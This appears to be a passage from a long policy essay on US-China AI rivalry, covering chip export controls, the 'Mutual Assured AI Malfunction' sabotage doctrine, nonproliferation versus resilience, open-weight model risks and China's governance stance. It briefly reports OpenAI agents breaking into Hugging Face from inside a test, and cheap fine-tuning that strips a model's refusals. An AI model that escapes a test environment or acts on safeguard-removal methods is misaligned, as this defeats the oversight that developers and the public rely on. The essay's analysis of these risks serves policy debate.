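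Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, got most of the attention. Senator Elizabeth Warren tried to shift some of it to the government. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she accuses Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asks "why our government let him do that". Her question is fair, because when a rule depends on exporters to notice suspicious customers, they have to look for reasons to turn down billions of dollars.

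### Whether the controls have slowed China

The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that U.S. export controls have not slowed China's AI development much. Its main evidence is that DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls, and that Huawei has made progress with chips.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the export controls than it looks. The company reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls and could legally sell to China until October 2023. So V3 shows that the first version had a loophole. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it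 had as much compute as it wanted. Clark works for a competitor of DeepSeek, but Liang had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

The chip controls have had a clear effect on the number of chips. The United States has about seven times as much of the AI compute sold since 2022 as China has, and Huawei is far from making up the difference. The effect on models is harder to see. AISI found that the best open models were closer to the frontier in hacking in 2026 than in 2025, which is not what we would expect if the controls were steadily widening the gap.

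One possible explanation is that Chinese developers can learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of American ones, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Chip controls don't prevent either. Another is that a lag measured in months may hide a growing difference in ability. If progress is now twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month lag today represents as much progress as a one-year lag did then.

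The controls may also matter more for using AI than for developing it. A country with few chips can train an excellent model and still be unable to run the many copies that its military or economy would need. The controls have probably reduced China's computing power a lot and the quality of its best models modestly. Nobody knows how far behind those models would be if the controls had been tight from the start.

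### Ahead in what?

Bauschard complains that people who want to "lead in AI" rarely say what they want to lead in. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, hospitals and cars. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. For each lead, he wants to know whether the capability works outside a benchmark, whether the other side has a defence against it, and whether the next release will end the lead.

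A sufficient lead can be defined in specific terms. In hacking, for instance, it would give defenders enough time to repair their systems before an enemy had a model that could exploit them. But American officials seldom set a target like this, and without one they can't tell when the lead is big enough to use some of it for safety.

The vagueness also hides a disagreement about policy. Huang's first principle is that the United States does best when the world's AI runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips widely. Scott wants to cut China off completely, and says of its access to advanced chips that "that door must be slammed shut". Both say they are defending American leadership, but Huang measures it by who uses American products and Scott by how little China gets. The January rule looks like a compromise between them, since it allows sales of good chips to China but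 reserves the best ones, and most of the supply, for Americans.

### Driving China to make its own

ASML has told Dutch members of parliament that the MATCH Act could backfire and provoke retaliation, and the Dutch trade minister flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. In July, when the three bills were first added to the defence package, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China can hurt other countries in return, and by May 2025 it had answered earlier controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which carmakers and many other manufacturers need. The Cairo Review puts the cost of the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars.

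The deeper worry, which is probably right to some extent, is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market and so help create the independent industry that Washington fears. But China wanted that industry anyway. A 2015 plan aimed for the country to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025. In September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that Washington still allowed them to have. If Beijing turns down chips it could buy, selling it more won't make it give up on making its own.

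The objection works better against controls on chips than on the machines that make them. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips can buy Huawei's, but Huawei can't make many without foreign equipment and memory. This is a good reason for the United States to care more about the sales of ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, than about Nvidia's. It is also why the Dutch are so annoyed, since their companies and workers would pay for a policy chosen by the US Congress.

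The Cairo Review also doubts the military reason for the controls, because the Chinese companies that build the most advanced models are civilian and have few links to the armed forces. But civilian companies' models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers got GLM-5.3, built by the civilian company Z.ai, to produce working attacks on Firefox.

### How the lead looks from Beijing

An overwhelming American lead might frighten China into acting recklessly. Bauschard writes that it could look to Beijing "like a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review adds that either country might attack the other's data centres, and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make this more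 likely.

Supporters of the lead can reply that deterrence still works. An attack on Taiwan or on American data centres could start a nuclear war, and Chinese leaders would have to prefer that risk to coming second in AI. China has also responded to four years of export controls with trade measures, not force. But the American lead during those years was a matter of months, so China's restraint is weak evidence of how it would react to a lead that threatened its ability to defend itself.

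Supporters of primacy have trouble answering this objection because it rests on their own premise, that AI will decide which countries can defend themselves. If that is true, China has good reason to be alarmed by an American lead. If it is false, the lead is worth much less than they think, and the United States can give up more of it for safety. Washington could make the lead less frightening by promising not to use it in certain ways, for example against China's nuclear forces, but only if Beijing believed a government whose declared aim is global dominance.

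## The case for denying dangerous AI to hostile actors, and the case for resilience instead

If an American lead frightened China enough, China might attack American data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, now leads Meta's work on superintelligence. Under their strategy, which needs no treaty, the great powers would deter one another from using AI to dominate the world, and each would keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states.

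In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the second half of this plan. They expect powerful AI to spread regardless of what governments do, and would rather protect attackers' likely targets.

### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The argument has four steps:

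1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might find its rivals' nuclear submarines or learn to shoot down all their missiles. If it lost control of the superintelligence instead, its rivals would be in just as much danger.
2. The rivals therefore can't afford to let it finish, whichever outcome they expect.
3. They can stop it, because sabotaging an AI project is easier than protecting one. Insiders can tamper with training data, and hackers can attack a data centre's cooling. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.
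4. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to try for dominance in the first place.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a rival six months behind would soon lag by what used to be five years of progress.

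Escalation would follow steps that governments had discussed in advance, from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally missile strikes on data centres. Governments would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

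### Whether the threat would stop anyone

To deny dangerous AI to hostile actors, a government has to notice when a rival is getting close to having it, be able to stop that rival, and do so without starting a war. Critics doubt that governments can meet any of these conditions.

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack. A rival might also train its models in secret or spread the work over many sites. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the strategy's proponents acknowledge.

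Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion is recognisable and that most projections have it taking months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that a somewhat vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no country has tested the threshold.

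This reply is weaker than it was in 2025. AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies, so a full recursion would probably happen gradually, as people approved fewer and fewer of the steps. Satellite photographs wouldn't show that change, but a spy inside the company might notice it. Hendrycks and Khoja think spying is easy because security at most labs is "remarkably lax".

Some recent evidence suggests that data centres are easy to damage. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). But Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes failed in their aim of derailing the region's AI plans. Stopping an American or Chinese project would be far harder. Mazarr,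 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that nobody needs to hit every target, since powerful states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

The threat of sabotage may also give a state too little reason to stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research institute RAND, points out that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a government thinks sabotage has a 90% chance of succeeding. It still has a 10% chance of getting superintelligence if it goes ahead, and no chance if it holds back. The threat deters it only if going ahead has some other downside, such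 as wasted money or a wider conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but argue that it would have to divert money from research to protection, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. Those are real benefits, though they would slow a race rather than prevent one. If the expense doesn't deter a government, the plan has to rely on fear of a wider conflict, which is odd for a plan meant to keep sabotage limited.

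Sabotage carries a serious risk of escalation because the target may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking such retaliation. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), find it hard to imagine either country going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, but easier if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States has risked nuclear war before, over missiles in Cuba.

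Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress with near paranoia. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could strike back after an attack and so could wait. MAIM gives states a reason to strike before it is too late. It also gives them a reason to race to superintelligence, since a state that got there before it was attacked could probably prevent the attack.

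Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without their doctrine. This is partly right, because governments will surely spy on one another's AI projects whether or not anyone publishes a theory of it. They also describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

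Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they hide, disperse and defend their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. This is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks wants, and the choice depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side gains control over the other. If he is right, well-protected data centres would reassure everyone, but if superintelligence arrives suddenly, they would protect whoever is seeking dominance. Agreeing on a ladder of responses seems useful in either case, but relying on sabotage to keep a determined superpower from racing would be unwise.

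### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Terrorists are much harder to deter than governments, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what they can get hold of. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise, and they fear what a similar group could do with guidance from an AI.

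Advocates of denial would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer of each chip, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Rivals could cooperate on this, as they did in the 1990s when the United States paid to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. The comparison with uranium works best for training models. A group that only wants to run an existing model needs just a few chips, too few for inspectors to notice.

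The finished model's weights therefore need protection too. Companies would give access only to employees who needed it, watch for insiders who might leak the weights, and vet new staff more thoroughly than American law now allows. The government would share what it knows about hackers' methods.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't try to make model weights safe from China, because they think that could take years and would mean removing many foreign researchers. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. A 2024 RAND study of model security judged that companies would need about five years and government help to reach the highest of its five levels of protection, which is meant to withstand the best state hackers. Settling for less is reasonable if the main fear is terrorism, because China has its own reasons not to hand a weapon to terrorists.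 But it is a bad choice for anyone counting on the American lead in AI, since stealing the weights could quickly wipe out that lead.

For models the public can use, the plan relies on several layers of safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and build in "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. By 2025, some systems had withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. A virologist with a good reason to ask about pathogens could have the restrictions lifted after proving their identity.

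Narayanan and Kapoor think such safeguards will always be brittle, because a model usually lacks the context that would show what its work is for. Someone planning to steal passwords might ask it to summarise an employee's public posts and then write a friendly email. Marketing departments make the same requests. The objection is strong for fraud and ordinary hacking but weaker for biological weapons, where some requests have so few innocent purposes that a company can refuse them from anyone it hasn't vetted.

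### Checks on cloud customers and DNA orders

Someone without chips can rent them, so cloud companies could check who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large, potentially dangerous models. It had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office. In May 2025, the department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a Chinese customer is training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule on remote access goes further, but it targets Chinese companies and wouldn't catch a terrorist in Europe who rents eight chips under a false name.

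The European Union has no general requirement for cloud companies to identify customers who rent AI chips, because the AI Act deals mainly with those who develop and deploy AI. China has the strictest identity rules. Its Cybersecurity Law makes internet companies verify their users' real names. Those rules also help the government find its critics, which is a reason for democracies to limit checks to large rentals.

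Screening DNA orders is a more direct defence against biological weapons. Many laboratories order DNA from suppliers, who can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens. Most large suppliers do this voluntarily, but not always well. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. A year later, Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software did not detect them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

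No major government had made screening compulsory for every supplier by the start of 2026:

- **United States:** A 2024 policy told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would cover privately funded buyers as well.
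- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.
- **China:** The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register certain sensitive equipment and biological agents and forbids individuals to own them. It sets out no detailed duty to screen DNA orders.

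This gap is remarkable because screening is cheap and doesn't slow down any AI company, and both Hendrycks and his critics support it. It would also help against a terrorist who had never used AI.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor define nonproliferation as any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Their main objection is that these limits can't last, because the methods for building AI are public, the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, and criminals won't apply for licences. A government that wants to keep dangerous AI scarce will have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres and, eventually, control what researchers may publish.

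Uranium was easier to restrict than AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, notes that nuclear weapons depend on a material that is hard to get. Even so, keeping them scarce took decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and sometimes military force. The paper finds a closer parallel to AI in encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

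They also think scarcity creates its own dangers. If a few companies supply everyone, a single flaw exposes all their users, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through machines that nearly all ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on keeping AI scarce is also badly prepared for when someone leaks a model. And fewer outsiders can study the models for faults.

The alternative to denying hostile actors dangerous AI is resilience, which means making attacks less likely to succeed and limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, track dangerous biological materials, and build early warning systems. The best argument for resilience is that it doesn't require anyone to settle how dangerous AI will become, since a well-defended hospital is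 safer whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or an escaped AI.

Resilience also has an advantage over the treaties and speed limits that others propose, because a state can build it alone without falling behind. RAND argued in July 2026 that even modest advantages in resilience could let nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later.

The usual reply is that attackers have the advantage in the worst cases. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that a virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a cure. Even the first Covid vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, reached the public about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments should put the barriers there. But those barriers are also a form of denial. Both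 sides agree on keeping dangerous DNA away from terrorists, and they disagree about whether to try to keep AI from them too.

The journalist Derek Thompson made a different objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise it, AI develops abilities that its makers didn't foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from releasing products that are too dangerous. Defenders can't harden a target against an attack nobody has thought of. This supports testing each model before release, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a fairly modest intervention that could give defenders more time.

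They admit that the American government isn't good at the work resilience requires. Many agencies, legislators and local bodies have to act together, while a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order. This is a serious weakness in their plan, because a power company that hasn't replaced its old software in fifteen years won't necessarily do so after being shown that it should.

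### What the AI of 2026 does to the argument

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay, written in April 2025, has aged badly. They expected that a system which took orders too literally or lacked common sense would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it power over important ones. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, which they could do without first being trusted with anything important.

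The essay also relied on defenders having the same tools as attackers and knowing their own systems better. That has worked well for browsers and large technology companies. But each security fix a developer publishes also shows attackers where the hole was, and GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into attacks. Firefox can update itself on most computers within days, but hospitals, power grids and water plants may run old software for years because they can't stop to replace it. These institutions lose the most as AI shortens the time it takes to write an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor now write that such institutions are "at real risk" and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

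Other evidence supports the case for resilience. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain has seen so far exploit weaknesses that ordinary precautions would remove, and no security team was watching the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into for $168. Low prices could also help defenders. If a hospital could use the same model, it could test its defences for a few hundred dollars instead of paying for expensive experts, though it would still need somebody to fix what the model found.

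On balance, the events of 2026 have made resilience more urgent but less sufficient. Resilience can't do much about a superintelligence that no human defence could withstand. It might protect a city's water supply, but it offers little help with a race between armed forces, since the 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI.

### Open-weight models as the test

Denial clearly fails if anyone can soon download models as capable as those the leading companies keep private. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that the delay is "at most a few months", which is not far from the measured lags of four to eight months.

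Figures like these can hide large differences between skills. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI described a test in which models had to work out a material's thermal properties using a simulation that was sometimes wrong. Clark reported that when the simulation left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, and the open-weight models never were. A large part of what an amateur weapon-maker lacks is presumably the ability to notice when an experiment isn't going as expected. So open models may be further behind in the skills that matter most for biological weapons than in hacking, although a physics exercise is only weak evidence of this.

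The value of a six-month delay depends on who uses it. Six months is plenty of time to repair a browser but almost none to repair a national power grid. Restricting a model only postpones the problem unless the government uses the time to strengthen the most exposed systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that short-term restrictions might help in this way.

Users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model. In 2023, researchers removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a little further training, for under $200. A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is no hidden knowledge to recover. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and Britain's AISI did this with texts about dangerous biology. The model still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it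 the subject, and there was little loss of ability elsewhere. It could still use the information if someone put it in the question. The method is also less likely to work for hacking, because knowing how to repair software provides much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They report that some models without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology tests in early 2025. Open models catch up quickly, so some have probably reached that level since. The ban may not be too late, because a model that does well on written tests may not be able to help someone make a virus in a laboratory. But governments would need to set the limit by what a model helps people do in practice. OpenAI showed one way to check this in August 2025. Before releasing its gpt-oss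 models, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell below its threshold for high risk. Governments could require the same test of anyone who wants to publish weights.

Once a model's weights are public, a government can ask popular websites to stop hosting them, but that would mainly inconvenience casual users. It can do more by controlling access to hardware. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Running the model therefore takes at least nine chips, which cost about $280,000 to buy but perhaps $25 an hour to rent. Most people who wanted to misuse such a model would have to rent, so checks on cloud customers would give the authorities a chance to catch them. The checks won't stop everyone, because smaller and compressed models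 need less hardware, and Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a prototype virus that runs open-weight models on the computers it infects.

The leading state's best remaining asset is the stronger model it hasn't released. Defenders with early access can look for the flaws that criminals will be able to find with an open model half a year later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants are steps in this direction, though Narayanan and Kapoor rightly call them insufficient. Repairing widely used software protects a clinic in Kenya as well as one in Ohio, if someone at each clinic installs the update. Many clinics can't pay someone to do that, and helping them would cost the United States or China very little.

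## China's position and the claims of other states

Most of the proposals so far come from Americans, and most depend on China signing MIRI's treaty, matching Amodei's slowdown, or stopping its companies from publishing dangerous weights. Chinese leaders agree that they have a responsibility for AI, by which they mainly mean sharing the technology and keeping it under human control. They have not promised to develop it more slowly.

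### What Chinese leaders ask for

President Xi Jinping briefly stated China's position at the White House on 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of his remarks, he said that China and the United States have "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. He accepted that they would compete, but wanted the competition "kept within bounds". Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that, in talks with Trump that day, he said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent misuse.

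This is the argument from capacity, and Xi leads one of the two states it applies to most. But he spoke of a responsibility to develop AI as well as to manage it, and he named no limit that either country should accept. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) read this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, and by comparison Xi could sound cautious without offering anything.

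The fullest official statement of China's position is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Only the tenth of its thirteen points is mainly about safety. It asks governments to assess risks, sort them into tiers, test AI systems and share information about threats. It sets no threshold for capability or computing power, and it doesn't mention superintelligence or weapons. Most of the other points are about spreading AI through data centres, open-source software, shared data and help for poorer countries. The plan asks "leading countries in AI" for joint laboratories, training programmes and mutual recognition of safety assessments. Officials in poorer countries such as Kenya might well find the plan more attractive than anything in Amodei's essays.

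The plan also calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Xi was a little more direct in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, where he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). He did not mention chips, but American export controls are the obvious target. The principle is less convincing because China cited national security for its own controls on rare earths in 2025.

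China wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for making AI rules, and it has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement. So far the organisation looks more like an aid agency than a regulator. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no power to inspect a developer or limit a model. The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and his government published a plan for cooperation on data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation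 on AI* (2026).

### What China requires of its own developers

China's binding rules on generative AI deal mostly with content. The national standard for services that use it lists 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. Catastrophic risks appear in vaguer documents. Since 2025 the national emergency plan has listed AI alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. A January 2026 change to the Cybersecurity Law committed the state to monitoring AI risks better, but did not specify what developers must do.

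The most detailed treatment is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drew up the framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework includes a principle on preventing loss of control, a scheme for grading risks and an appendix on agents. Amodei cites recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow down, whereas TC260 still makes promoting innovation its "first priority".

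The framework is guidance, not law, but it may well shape later rules. In its analysis of the previous version, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called TC260 "China's most influential AI standards body". Enforcement is the weaker point. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an otherwise upbeat report, quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' safeguards, and testing for poisoned training data and backdoors hidden in open-source components. If he is right, Beijing would have trouble checking whether companies had obeyed an order to make their models safe.

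Chinese developers generally publish less about safety than the leading American ones. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025. It published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI that sets "red lines" for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and it tested Chinese and foreign models against them. DeepSeek added a safety assessment to the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* that September. When the Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety practices in late 2025, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got about a D, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and xAI did about as badly as the Chinese companies, so nationality explains only part of the difference.

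Z.ai made the safety promises at the Seoul summit and signed the call for red lines. But it also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026). He has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. That would explain why they discuss self-improvement so calmly. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for example, has called it "a very plain idea".

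### How China answered the calls to slow down

The first official Chinese response to Amodei was hostile. On 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Two days later, the newspaper also criticised the rest of the American debate in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which cites Chinese experts who think that Americans who want a slowdown and those who oppose one share the goal of containing China.

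Guo was milder on 15 September. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he says that the speed of AI makes it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". His wording closely follows a line near the end of Xi's July speech, published in full in Xinhua's *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), so this was probably settled policy. He pointed to the new framework and the UN, and did not endorse slowing down.

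Prominent scientists have said much the same more bluntly. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount." He wants regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). But Chinese scientists are not unanimous. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most eminent computer scientist, signed the call for red lines. In January the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why superintelligence worries the world. One of the two speakers, Zeng Yi, runs a Beijing institute for AI safety.

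Amodei had made it easy for Beijing to refuse. He warned in his essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the world, and he wanted to keep restricting China's chips while asking it to cooperate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants help with safety while limiting China's access to computing power. Cooperation could include measures that need no extra chips, such as warnings about escaped agents or a shared test for biological risks before anyone publishes a model's weights. It is much harder to see why China would accept a ceiling on its progress while the chip restrictions remain.

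### Whether China talks about safety because it is behind

Sceptics in Washington suspect that China talks about human control of AI because it is behind and wants the leader to pause. China has far less computing power than the United States, and much of what it asks for, including open-source software and an end to technology barriers, would help it catch up.

Whether a slowdown helps the follower depends on how it is designed. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. If only the United States stops for six months, China catches up. If both stop for a year and then resume, China is still six months behind, though it could spend the year building chip factories. If both may advance only to a fixed level of ability, the United States gets there first and has to wait while China catches up. A follower should therefore welcome a pause by the leader alone or a shared cap on ability,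 but be wary of a joint pause, particularly if the leader keeps its export controls in place throughout.

Events in September 2026 are hard to reconcile with the sceptical reading that Chinese talk of safety is chiefly a device for slowing the Americans. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking to slow down, and if that was Beijing's aim, it only had to praise the idea. Instead, it accused Amodei of fearmongering. A sceptic can answer that praise would have invited a request for China to slow down too, but governments often praise proposals they have no intention of following.

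The Communist Party's publications for Chinese readers also suggest that China's warnings about AI are not meant only to fool Americans. In mid-November, the party's theory journal for officials, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and it may have been the journal's own view.

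None of this shows that China would accept a limit that required a sacrifice. Its leaders most likely take the risks fairly seriously but care more about catching up, and expect to manage the risks while doing so. They might agree to restraint that left China no further behind, but nobody has publicly offered them that.

### Risk without a vote

Almost four in five people live outside the United States and China. A pandemic or a hijacked internet would reach them too, and they have no say over either government. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He wants every nation to take part in governing it.

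The UN has begun to provide one. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, which China's action plan had supported in advance:

- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on what is known about AI's risks and benefits. It may not prescribe policy.
- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a yearly meeting of governments and others, with its first session scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

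The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the panel an overreach. Neither body can make binding decisions, and both deal only with civilian AI, so they can't do much about a military race. The panel could still be useful to governments such as Indonesia's, which have to judge whether Amodei or Huang is right about the dangers and currently get most of their information from companies with products to sell.

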